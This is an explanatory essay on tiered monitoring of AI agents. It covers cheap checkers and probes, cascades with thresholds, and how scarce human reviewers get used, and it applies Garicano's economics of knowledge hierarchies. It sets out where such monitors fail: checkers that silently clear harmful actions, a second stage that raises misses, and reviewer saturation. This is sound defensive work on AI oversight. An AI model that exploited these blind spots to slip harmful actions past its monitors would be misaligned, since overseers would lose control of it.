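# How tiered AI monitoring should route cases between cheap checkers and scarce human reviewers

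## What is tiered monitoring, and what has to be decided?

Tiered monitoring oversees AI systems in stages. A cheap automatic check covers everything, a more expensive check covers what the first one flags, and people judge the few cases that remain. Companies use it to screen users' requests to language models and to watch AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so they can run commands, edit files or send messages with little human direction.

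Monitoring is tiered because agents work faster than people can read, and an organisation can run a great many of them at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource, since a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds. If people give every action the same scrutiny, their workload grows with the number of actions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), output then rises until the reviewers skim, the queue stalls, or the team weakens the check.

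Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, was built to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each developer faced dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic took it as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. It has since made an automatic checker the default on most of its plans. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this kind of reviewer overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. The study advises organisations to set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the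 load exceeds it, to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how small a share of cases people end up seeing. The system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) in five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in ten thousand, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

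### Tiers, checkers and reviewers

A tier is one level of checking. It settles some cases and escalates the rest, meaning it passes them up to the next level. A case may be a single action, a user's request or a whole trajectory, depending on what the system monitors. The lower tiers use checkers, which are automatic monitors that give each case a score, or sometimes just a yes or no. The top tier uses reviewers, who are people. A cascade is a series of checkers arranged in order of cost, where each after the first checks only the cases that the previous one escalated.

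The simplest tiers are fixed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that automatically allows a list of actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits inside the user's own project, since the user can review them later in the version history. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a language model judges whether the user authorised them. Jarmak recommends a similar order: rules for exact violations, a model where context matters, and people for the final decision. Jarmak concedes, however, that this recommendation rests on one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured the approach independently.

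A probe is a different kind of cheap checker. As a language model processes text, it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers that encode what it has read so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The monitored model computes them anyway, so the only added cost is running the probe. Running a second language model of similar ability over all the traffic could double the cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and put their cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model checker's.

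Their cascade uses two thresholds, which are scores at which a tier changes what it does with a case. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system lets the request through. If it is at or above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. A language model decides the cases in between, where the probe's score is inconclusive. A tier can therefore let a case through, block it or escalate it, but a tier with only one threshold can do only two of these.

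### The three decisions

Whoever builds such a system has to decide how many tiers to use, which cases each tier settles by itself, and where to set the thresholds.

Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic policy and send people any that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or uncertain. Foster weighs the delay and the demand on reviewers' attention from escalating a case against the risk of letting the agent act alone. Neither says how to set the thresholds that determine this balance. Lowering the threshold for escalation catches more harmful cases but also escalates more harmless ones. An extra tier reduces the number of cases that reach people, but it adds running costs and delay, and it will wrongly clear some harmful cases that the tier below had flagged.

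These decisions depend on each other, so a company can't make them one at a time. A threshold that suits a company with fifty reviewers will send more cases than two reviewers can handle, and a second checker may be worth having only because the first is set to flag many cases.

### An invented example

A worked example makes the dependence easier to see. Its figures are fictional, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real company.

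Suppose a firm's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The first checker looks at all of them and flags 90 of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, which makes 5,085 flags. The second checker, a language model, looks at the flagged actions and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 181 cases. The firm's reviewers can read 200 cases a day, so they read all of these, and they recognise 80% of the harmful actions among them. The firm therefore stops about 65 of the 100 harmful actions.

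| Tier | Cases it sees | Harmful among them | Prevalence | Harmful actions it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Second checker | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% | 9 |
| Reviewers | about 181 | 81 | 45% | about 16 |

A miss is a harmful case that gets through. There are about 35 misses a day, spread over all three tiers. A false alarm is a harmless case that a tier flags or blocks. Prevalence is the share of cases at a given tier that are harmful. The two checkers raise it from one in a thousand to nearly one in two by the time cases reach the reviewers.

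In the invented firm, the second checker cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.1% but raises misses from 10% to 19%. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Code, where a language-model checker first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on each action, then reasons more slowly about the ones it flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. On 52 real dangerous actions, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but a rise makes sense, because a second stage that can only clear flagged actions will clear some dangerous ones along with the harmless ones.

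### Why a low false-alarm rate still swamps the reviewers

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds tolerable. It produces 4,995 false alarms a day, though, because there are 99,900 harmless actions for it to work on, and against them stand 90 real flags. The general rule follows from counting both groups. If p is the prevalence, t the share of harmful cases that a checker flags and f its false-alarm rate, then

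share of flags that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, the second term of the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. Jarmak notes that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. Suppose the invented firm bought a far better first checker that caught all 100 harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The checker would still raise 1,099 flags a day, more than five times what the reviewers can read, and only 9% of them would be for harmful actions. To stay within 200 cases a day without missing any harmful actions, a single checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

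The same rule is easier to use with odds. Each checker multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by t/f. The first multiplies them by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), which turns 1 to 999 into roughly 1 to 55. The second multiplies them by 45, which brings them to roughly 45 to 55, close to even. Two mediocre checkers in a row can therefore raise the odds as much as one extraordinary checker.

Multiplying the checkers' rates works only if the second checker's rates hold for the cases that reach it. A harmless action that the first checker flagged probably has something odd about it, so it is more likely than most harmless actions to score high on the second checker too. If a firm measures each checker separately on everyday traffic and multiplies the results, it will probably underestimate how many cases both checkers flag.

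Without the second checker, the reviewers would face 5,085 flags a day and could read only 200. If they picked at random, they would come across three or four harmful actions a day and stop about three, instead of 65. With no checkers at all, they would come across one harmful action every five days. Even with both checkers, the reviewers have little spare capacity. If the first checker's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, their daily pile would grow from 181 cases to 201, and they could no longer finish it.

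### What monitoring costs

Five costs enter into the decisions. The example puts prices on four of them, as fictional as its other figures.

Running the checkers is the smallest cost. A call to the second checker costs $0.05, so the day's 5,085 calls come to about $250, and the first checker is cheap enough to ignore. Reviewer time costs $20 a case, or about $3,600 a day for 181 cases. Having reviewers read all 100,000 actions would cost $2 million a day and take 500 times the staff.

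A miss costs $10,000, so 35 misses a day cost around $350,000, far more than the firm's total spending on monitoring. Real misses range from a deleted scratch file to a leaked customer database, and their costs vary too much for a single figure to be accurate for all of them. A firm that fears a rare catastrophe would want to set the cost of missing each case according to its stakes.

Blocking a harmless action costs $200, for the interrupted work and the time someone spends sorting it out. This figure depends heavily on what happens after the block. In Claude Code, the agent is told why the action was refused and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic. If every block ended the session, the same error rate would be much harder to tolerate.

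Delay is the only factor here without a figure, because its effect depends on whether the agent waits. Jarmak points out that if the agent carries on while a case is pending, the refusal may arrive after other steps have built on the action, but if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work.

Because attacks are rare, a rise in the false-alarm rate can cost the firm more than an equal rise in the miss rate, even though one miss costs as much as fifty wrongful blocks. If the first checker blocked whatever it flagged, one more percentage point on its false-alarm rate would add 999 wrongful blocks a day, at a cost of about $200,000, while one more point on its miss rate would add a single miss, at $10,000. Kramár and colleagues likewise counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, partly because attacks are so rare.

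These prices also give a reason to doubt the example's assumption that people should make the final decision on all 181 cases. Blocking all of them without review would stop 81 harmful actions instead of 65. It would also block 100 harmless ones, at a cost of $20,000, but stopping the 16 additional harmful actions would prevent about $160,000 in losses. This comparison holds only if each wrongful block costs $200 and users don't start working around the system. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that a case should go to a person just because it is suspicious.

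### Three bodies of theory

Researchers in other fields have worked on versions of this problem. The economics of problem-solving hierarchies, which the economist Luis Garicano began, studies organisations where many workers handle the common problems and pass the rest to a few experts. It addresses which problems each level should keep and how many levels are worth having. Selective prediction studies classifiers that may decline to answer when they are unsure. It deals with where to set the threshold for answering, given that a classifier that answers less often is usually right more often when it does. Learning to defer trains a system to hand over a case when the expert would judge it better, because escalating an unsure case doesn't help if the next tier would do no better. The system therefore has to model the expert's mistakes as well as its own.

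## Who should handle which case, according to the economics of problem-solving hierarchies?

An expert radiologist can apply the same knowledge to any number of X-rays, but reading each one takes time. Garicano and Hubbard (2016) use this example in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* to explain why junior radiologists diagnose the routine cases and ask an expert only about the ones they find difficult. This arrangement lets the expert's knowledge help far more patients than the expert could see alone.

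Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, worked out which cases each level of a problem-solving hierarchy should settle and which it should pass up. The paper is about firms that make things, where a person either knows the answer to a problem or doesn't, but a monitoring system faces much the same trade-off. Making a lower tier competent at one more kind of case costs money, but otherwise every case of that kind takes up time at the tier above.

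### The model

Each production worker meets one problem per unit of time, and produces one unit of output only if they can solve it or someone else supplies the answer. Garicano arranges all possible problems along a line from the most common to the rarest and measures knowledge as a length along this line. Someone with knowledge z can solve every problem from the start of the line up to z. F(z) is the share of problems in that stretch, and f(z) is how often problems at z come up.

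Learning costs each person c per unit of length, whether the problems in that stretch are common or rare. In this model, a hard problem is one that comes up so rarely that few people find it worth learning to solve.

Each question takes h units of the helper's time and none of the asker's. Garicano assumes h is less than 1, since explaining a solution takes less time than carrying it out. The helper spends this time even if they turn out not to know the answer, because it takes time to find that out.

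*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the research that followed, begins with a worker who has nobody to ask. Learning to solve problems up to z yields output F(z) and costs cz, so the worker gains from learning more until f(z) = c, where f(z) is how often problem z comes up. Problems past that point come up too rarely to repay the cost of learning to solve them.

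Garicano assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem also can't tell who could, so the question goes to one person after another. Workers who know whom to ask don't need a hierarchy. For example, someone with an electrical fault goes to an electrician, as Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*.

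*Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) relaxes this assumption by letting workers identify a problem without solving it. If identifying problems costs as much as solving them, Garicano's hierarchy is still best. If identifying them costs little, workers send the problems they identify directly to whoever can solve them, and only unidentified problems go to the top. By the same logic, if a cheap checker can tell a suspected data leak from a suspected cyberattack, it might be better to send each directly to its own specialist than to pass both through the same tiers.

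Garicano also assumes that workers always know when they are stuck, so they never mistake a wrong answer for a right one. That assumption is much harder to accept when the workers are machines.

### The shape of the best organisation

Garicano shows that a firm's best arrangement has four features. One is specialisation, in which a single group produces and everybody else only answers questions. A person who did both jobs would have to learn to solve common and rare problems, and would use each kind of knowledge only part of the time.

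Knowledge also doesn't overlap between levels. The solvers, who answer questions, never hear about problems that someone below them could handle, so they would gain nothing from knowing how to solve those problems.

The production workers learn the most common problems, and each layer of solvers learns rarer ones than the layer below. This is management by exception, and Garicano proves that it is best by swapping what two layers know. Suppose that 10% of problems are of type A and 2% are of type B, and that both types are equally hard to learn. If 1,000 production workers know B and the solvers know A, the workers ask 100 questions about A per unit of time. Each question takes 0.2 units of a solver's time (h = 0.2), so the questions occupy 20 solvers full-time. If the two groups swap, the workers ask only 20 questions, which four solvers can answer. Each person still learns the same amount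 and the firm still solves the same problems, but 16 solvers are free for other work. The same swap saves solvers' time whenever the upper layer knows the more common of two sets of problems that are equally hard to learn.

The firm is also a pyramid, with fewer people in each higher layer. This is because each layer receives only the problems that the layer below could not solve, and helping takes less time than producing. The span of control is the number of people in one layer for each person in the layer above.

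In Garicano's pyramid, nobody checks the answers given by the layer below. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) contrasts his work with a different kind of hierarchy, in which tasks differ in how well other people can monitor them, and people higher up influence the pay of those below by reporting on them. Tiered AI monitoring exists to check the agents, but cases move between its tiers much as problems move through Garicano's firm.

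### How much each layer should learn

To get exact answers, Garicano assumes that the frequency of problems falls off exponentially, so the share of problems beyond the point z is e^(−λz). The parameter λ measures how predictable the work is. When λ is large, a few common kinds of problem make up nearly all of the work.

Suppose that passing one problem up costs the firm g, counting the time and learning of everyone who then works on it. In the exponential case g is the same at every layer, because cutting off the common end of an exponential curve leaves a curve of the same shape. A production worker with knowledge z can learn a little more at a cost of c per unit of length, and this saves λe^(−λz) questions per unit of length. The worker should therefore stop learning when

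c = λe^(−λz) · g.

*Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) derives a version of Garicano's results by another method. Its general rule is that each layer learns until learning a little more would cost as much as passing the unsolved problems on.

A solver follows the same rule, but at h = 0.2 it handles five problems in the time a production worker takes to handle one, so the same piece of knowledge is useful five times as often. The solver gains from learning more until hc = λe^(−λz) · g, where z now starts where the layer below stopped.

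Let s = λg/(hc). The production workers then leave 1/(hs) of all problems unsolved, and each layer of solvers leaves 1/s of the problems that reach it. Each layer of solvers therefore needs 1/s as many people as the layer below, so s is also the span of control.

What remains is to find s itself. Garicano looks for the arrangement with the highest output per person after learning costs. In that arrangement everybody's time is worth the same, and the output of each production worker exactly covers the worker's own time and learning and the cost of the questions the worker asks. Together these conditions give

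s = λ/c − ln h.

Production workers learn a length of ln(hs)/λ, and each layer of solvers learns ln(s)/λ. After L layers, counting the production workers as one, the share of problems still unsolved is

1 / (h · s^L).

The formulas apply only when hs is greater than 1. Otherwise ln(hs) is zero or negative, which means production workers should learn nothing and pass every problem up.

Take λ/c = 5 and h = 0.2. The span of control is 5 − ln 0.2, or about 6.6. A firm with 1,000 production workers would look like this, if it could hire fractions of a person:

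| Layer | People | Problems received | Problems solved | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 244 | 756 |
| First solvers | 151 | 756 | 642 | 114 |
| Second solvers | 23 | 114 | 97 | 17 |
| Third solvers | 3.5 | 17 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Fourth solvers | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

After three layers, only 1.7% of the problems remain unsolved. The production workers solve 24%, while the first layer of solvers, with less than a sixth as many people, solves 64%. Each solver has learned nearly seven times as much as a production worker, because a solver's knowledge gets much more use.

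If they had nobody to ask, the same production workers would learn enough to solve 80% of their problems. In the hierarchy, they do better to learn much less, because the firm loses only about 0.26 units of output when they pass a problem up, compared with a full unit when it goes unsolved. The hierarchy raises output per person, after learning costs, from 0.48 to 0.74.

These figures are exact only if the firm can have as many layers as it wants. In a firm with a fixed number of layers, the people at the top have nobody to ask, so the firm loses the full unit on any problem they can't solve. They should then learn until they fail on only hc/λ of the problems they receive. In the example that is 4%, compared with 15% for a layer of solvers that has another layer above it.

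### Cheaper questions and cheaper knowledge

Small changes in the two costs can move a great deal of work between layers.

| Case | λ/c | h | Span of control | Solved by production workers | Unsolved after three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 24% | 1.7% |
| Cheaper questions | 5 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Cheaper knowledge | 10 | 0.20 | 11.6 | 57% | 0.3% |

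When each question takes less time, workers can rely more on other people's knowledge and need less of their own. Cutting h, the time per question, by a quarter reduces the share of problems that production workers solve from 24% to 3%. If h fell below about 0.144, they would learn nothing. The effect is so large partly because h starts close to that limit. At λ/c = 10, the same cut reduces their share from 57% to 44%.

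The solvers learn slightly more because each now answers more questions. Their span of control hardly changes. A solver who needs a quarter less time per question can answer a third more questions, but production workers now seek help with 97% of their problems, up from 76%, which uses up most of the time saved.

Cheaper knowledge has the opposite effect on who does the work. Halving c makes learning cheaper for solvers too, but this lowers the cost of passing a problem up only from 0.26 to 0.23. Learning becomes much cheaper relative to asking, so production workers learn more and keep most of their problems. Each solver can then support nearly twice as many workers.

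Doubling λ, which makes the work more predictable, would have the same effect on who solves what, because the shares depend only on λ/c and h. But solvers would learn about 35% less than at the starting point, because a shorter stretch of the line would cover the same share of problems. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire instead, they learn about 30% more.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide even matters of war and peace, because asking the government at home took so long. Faster communication moved those decisions to the capital. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a highly skilled physician, because information has become easier to look up.

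In a monitoring system, h corresponds to the time a case takes at the next tier, and c to the cost of making a tier reliable on one more kind of case. Better technology can move work up or down the tiers, depending on which of the two it lowers. If better tools let reviewers judge each case in half the time, then according to the theory, reviewers should get more cases and the tiers below should settle fewer. If a checker becomes cheaper to improve, it should settle more cases and pass on fewer.

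Monitoring is also likely to be far more predictable than the work in the example. In the previous section's invented firm, the first checker settled about 95% of the agents' actions by itself. With h still at 0.2, the production workers would settle that share only if λ/c were close to 100. A value that high is plausible when most of the agents' actions are routine.

### Why the exponential case sets no limit on layers

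In the example, every additional layer of solvers is worth having. Per problem it receives, a layer uses time and learning worth about 0.22 units of output and produces about 0.85 units. The next layer receives fewer problems, but they follow the same exponential pattern, so it can solve the same share of them with the same amount of learning. Because the resources it uses and its output shrink in the same proportion, a layer that receives three problems has the same net gain per problem as one that receives 756.

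The only limit on the number of layers is that people come in whole numbers. The fourth layer of solvers in the table has only enough work for half a person. The firm would need about 1,900 production workers to keep one person in that layer fully occupied, and about 12,600 to do the same in a fifth layer. Each extra layer therefore requires a firm 6.6 times as large.

This result depends on the shape of the curve. If the leftover problems became increasingly varied, each layer would have to learn more than the last to solve the same share of them, and eventually another layer would not be worth adding. The model also omits delay, which grows with every layer a problem passes through.

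Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a later version of the model in which every firm has exactly one person at the top. Adding a layer adds the fixed cost of paying one more highly knowledgeable manager, but it lowers the cost of each additional unit of output because everyone below can know less. For any given number of layers, average cost first falls and then rises as the firm grows. Firms with more layers reach their lowest average cost at a larger size, so a small firm with many layers would be extremely inefficient.

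This version also predicts how a firm changes as it grows. If it grows a little, it keeps the same layers, and everyone needs to know more so that managers don't run out of time. If it grows a lot, it does better to add a layer at the top, and everyone in the existing layers can then know less. How much a lower tier should handle therefore depends on whether there is another tier above it.

### Evidence from firms

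Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) tested these predictions in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, using about 450,000 yearly records of French manufacturers from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees by job category into up to four layers, from clerks and blue-collar workers to directors and paid owners, and used wages to measure knowledge. Firms with more layers were much larger. Average value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, was about €200,000 a year for firms with one layer and €8.9 million for firms with four.

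Wages changed as the theory predicts. Average pay fell in every existing layer when a firm added a new one, and rose in every layer when a firm grew without adding one. The falls came from changes in the mix of people in each layer, mainly through hiring workers with less experience, rather than from cuts to individual employees' wages.

The evidence for a pyramid is weaker. Among firms with two layers, 86% had at least as many hours in the lower layer as in the upper one. Among firms with four layers, hours stayed level or fell at every step up in only 57%. Job categories are a rough guide to who answers whose questions, which may account for some of the exceptions, but many firms don't have the shape that Garicano derived.

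Law firms are closer to the model, since partners and associates spend much of their time solving clients' problems. *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2007) reports that in larger markets, where lawyers specialise more narrowly, more of them work in hierarchies and each partner has more associates. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that associates earn more in offices where the partners earn more. This fits the prediction that the most knowledgeable managers work with the most capable subordinates, but they note that strong demand for an office's services could produce the same pattern.

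Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimate that hierarchy raises lawyers' output by at least 30%, compared with offices where partners could not delegate work to associates. They had no such offices to observe, so they calculated the figure from earnings and the number of associates per partner, using a model from the same family as Garicano's. The estimate assumes the theory is right and is not a separate test of it.

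Bloom and colleagues tested the opposite effects of c and h most directly, by combining a survey of American and European manufacturers with data on the software those firms used. Technologies that make information easier to get were associated with more freedom. Plant managers had more freedom to decide on investment, hiring and new products where the firm had software that gathers its data in one system, and production workers had more say over their own tasks where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing. Intranets, which make communication easier, were associated with less freedom for both groups.

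A firm's existing way of making decisions might have influenced which software it bought. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences that firms did not choose, such as their distance from the German town where the leading supplier of the data software started, and differences in telecommunications regulation between countries. The results became stronger. Intranets had no clear effect on how many people each plant manager supervised, as one would expect if managers answer each question faster but also receive more questions.

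## Does the economic model still hold when the lower tiers are machines?

Garicano's model describes firms with people in every layer, whereas tiered monitoring has people only at the top and software below them. Most of the model still applies. The difficulty is its assumption that anyone who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help.

### From the firm to the monitoring system

| In the firm | In monitoring | Fit |
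|---|---|---|
| Problem | Case to judge | Good, except that a firm soon sees whether it has solved a problem |
| Production worker | First checker | Loose, because a company can copy a checker at will |
| Solver | Reviewer, or a later checker | Good for reviewers, whose time is scarce |
| Learning cost (c) | Cost of training and running a checker | Loose, because one round of training serves every copy |
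| Helping cost (h) | Time a reviewer needs to understand a case | Good, except that some cases take much longer than others |

The helping cost carries over best. A reviewer, like a solver, can spend time on a case without settling it, for example by reading a long log and still not knowing whether the agent did anything wrong.

The learning cost carries over to machines less well. In Garicano's firm, each of 1,000 production workers has to learn the same thing separately. A company can train a checker once and copy it, so the training cost per case shrinks as traffic grows, while the running cost remains. Since lower tiers handle more of the work when knowledge is cheaper to acquire, they should settle a larger share of cases at a company with heavy traffic than at one with light traffic.

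Garicano's assumption that h is less than 1 does not hold when the checkers are machines, because a reviewer's judgment costs far more than a checker's. The invented firm can manage with a few reviewers only because its checkers send them so few cases.

Those few cases are also likely to be hard. *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo, 2015) studies a version of the model in which this effect is easy to calculate. If a worker can solve a share z of all problems and a solver can solve a larger share m, the solver can answer (m − z)/(1 − z) of the questions the worker asks. A solver who knows 90% of all problems can answer 80% of the questions from a worker who knows half of them, but only 50% of those from a worker who knows 80%. By the same logic, reviewers will get a larger share of their cases wrong when the checkers below them improve, even if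 the reviewers' own ability stays the same. A test on everyday cases would overstate how well reviewers do on escalated ones.

### An AI as worker, solver or adviser

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to an economy of this kind, with firms of at most two layers. People differ in how much they know, but all the AI agents know the same amount, and a firm can use as many as it rents computing power for. A solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers who each solve a share z of their problems. If h is 0.5, one solver can support about 3.5 AI workers that each solve 42.5% of their problems, or about 13 that each solve 85%.

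The results depend on whether the AI can work alone. An autonomous AI can attempt problems itself, as a worker, or answer people's questions, as a solver. A non-autonomous AI can only give advice. In monitoring, a checker that closes cases is autonomous, and one that only gives the reviewer a score and a summary is not.

If an autonomous AI knows about as much as the people who did routine work before it arrived, it takes over routine work and some of those people move up to problem-solving. The best solvers switch to supporting AI workers, so the remaining human workers have to get help from people who know less. If the AI instead knows as much as a solver, the weakest solvers move down to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to the AI.

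In the main version of the model, the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI as long as it doesn't know everything. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough, and people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose. An AI that can only advise is better for the least knowledgeable than an autonomous one, because it helps them without competing for their work. But it is worse for the most knowledgeable, and total output is lower because some computing power goes unused.

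A first checker that closes cases resembles an autonomous AI at worker level. The model then implies that the most valuable reviewers know much more than the checker, and that escalating a case to someone who knows no more than the checker achieves nothing.

The same reasoning applies to stacking checkers. Ide and Talamàs find that no firm uses the same AI in both layers, because the solver couldn't solve any problem the worker couldn't. If several AIs are available, firms use a weaker one only if it needs much less computing power. Probes easily meet this condition. Claude Code's checker also fits the economic model, even though the same checker makes both the quick judgment and the slower one. Reasoning for longer uses more computing power and can produce a better answer, so the slower stage counts as a different AI in the economic model.

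These results assume that there are always more problems to work on, but a monitoring system has only the cases that its agents produce. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers what happens when computing power exceeds the supply of problems. Autonomous AI then attempts all of them, and people who know less than the AI lose their work. Those who know more handle the exceptions, but fewer of them have work as the AI improves. If each problem still requires a person, human time becomes the bottleneck. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017. The variety of real cases and questions of liability have kept a person involved in each one, and radiologists' pay is at a record high. A rule that a person must approve every agent action would create the same bottleneck in monitoring, however good the checkers became.

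### Human verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this concern to the whole economy. They argue that people's capacity to verify what AI has done, rather than intelligence, will limit growth. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having people verify the result. The riskiest tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and the model predicts that such tasks will become more common.

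That prediction follows largely from its premises. Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of automation falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. But they also recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can process quickly, which would lower the cost of verification too. In Garicano's terms, such tools reduce h. Whether the gap widens depends on how fast each cost actually falls, which has to be measured.

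Other parts of the paper are closer to conjecture. It forecasts that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, and warns of a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output but little real value. It also warns that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the AI it audits. This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the auditor's job. In a cascade, the second checker receives only the cases the first has flagged, so it couldn't catch the first checker's misses even if they shared no blind spots. Shared blind spots cause harm when a company uses one AI to search the cases that another has cleared.

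Catalini and colleagues also disagree with Garicano about what experts need to know. In Garicano's model, solvers gain nothing from knowing the routine problems. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating it will leave fewer people able to verify anything later. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall shows that fewer young people are getting this experience, but it does not yet show a shortage of expertise. If they are right, a company whose checkers settle every routine case will need another way to train its reviewers.

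The two papers also differ on what companies do when verification is expensive. Garicano counts verification as part of the cost of turning a need into a task that AI can attempt. If that cost exceeds the value of the AI's work, nobody creates the task. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use the AI without verification, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. What a company does therefore depends largely on who pays for a miss, and a company that bears the full cost of its agents' mistakes has good reason to pay for reviewers.

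### Errors that never go up

A checker, unlike Garicano's workers, can make a silent error, which is a wrong decision made without any sign of doubt. If it gives a harmful action a low score, the system lets the action through and no higher tier reviews it.

In the example where production workers solve 24% of their problems, suppose they also wrongly close 5% of the remaining 76%, thinking they have solved them. Then 3.8% of all problems end wrongly at the bottom layer, and adding more layers can't recover them because the workers never pass them up.

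If each layer of solvers makes the same mistake with 5% of the problems it can't solve, the result looks like this:

| Layers | Unsolved if nobody makes silent errors | Unsolved with silent errors | Wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 71.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Adding layers brings the share of unsolved problems close to zero, but the share of wrongly closed problems never falls. After three layers, the wrongly closed share is more than twice the 1.7% that the original model leaves unsolved. The bottom layer makes most of these errors because it handles the most problems.

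The invented monitoring firm also has a floor of this kind. Its two checkers let 19 of the 100 harmful actions through, so even perfect reviewers could stop only 81.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures in people's dealings with AI agents, placed 152 of 695 incidents in a category for errors that went unnoticed until they had affected later actions or people. Somebody eventually discovered these incidents, so the figure can't show how common unnoticed errors are.

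One way to remove the floor is to have people check everything. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, adapt Garicano's model to an AI that gives confident wrong answers, and assume that workers check every answer and catch every error. Let v be the time needed to check an answer and r the time needed to redo a wrong one, both as shares of the time the task would take by hand. As long as the AI attempts only tasks that the firm's workers already know how to do, it saves labour if its error rate is below

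(1 − v)/r.

In one of their illustrations, v is 0.5 and r is 0.8, so the limit is 62.5%. An AI that is wrong more than half the time can still be worth using if people catch all its mistakes. The limit is stricter for harder tasks, because the firm must hire people who know enough to check the AI's work.

But with v at 0.5, even an AI that never made a mistake would save only half the labour, because people would still have to check all its work. Monitoring is tiered because people can't check everything. A company that lets checkers close cases has to accept some undetected errors. Random checks can help it estimate how many there are, but they catch only the errors in the cases sampled.

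Silent errors also give a company a reason to spend more on its lowest tier. In the example, passing a problem up costs the firm 0.26 units of output. If 5% of the problems that production workers can't solve never go up, and each of these costs D, the average cost of an unsolved problem becomes

0.95 × 0.26 + 0.05 × D.

When D is 1, which is the value of one lost unit of output, the average cost is about 0.30. If passing a problem up still costs 0.26, production workers should then learn enough to solve about a third of their problems instead of 24%. When D is 10, they should learn enough to solve about 73%. Human reviewers can't correct the first checker's silent errors, so having reviewers is not a good reason for a company to economise on that checker.

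### When some cases do more harm than others

In the original model, the firm loses the same amount of output for every unsolved problem. In monitoring, nearly all cases are harmless, and the harmful ones vary enormously in severity. The invented firm's first checker wrongly clears ten actions, which are only 0.01% of all actions but a tenth of the harmful ones.

If some wrongly closed problems do more harm than others, the lowest tier may need to learn a rarer type of problem before a more common one. Garicano's argument for teaching the lowest layer the most common problems used two types, A and B, which make up 10% and 2% of the problems met by 1,000 workers, one each. Suppose the workers wrongly close 5% of the problems they don't know. If they know A, they wrongly close one B problem and pass up 19. If they know B, they wrongly close five A problems and pass up 95, which takes about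 15 more solvers. Teaching them B first is better only if one wrongly closed B problem does enough harm to outweigh both the five wrongly closed A problems and the cost of the extra solvers.

Garicano's order is therefore still better unless the loss from one mishandled B exceeds the combined loss from five mishandled As and the expense of 15 extra solvers. A deleted scratch file would fall far below that threshold, but a leaked customer database might exceed it. For harms that severe, the first checker should be trained to recognise the rare case, even though it will seldom use that training.

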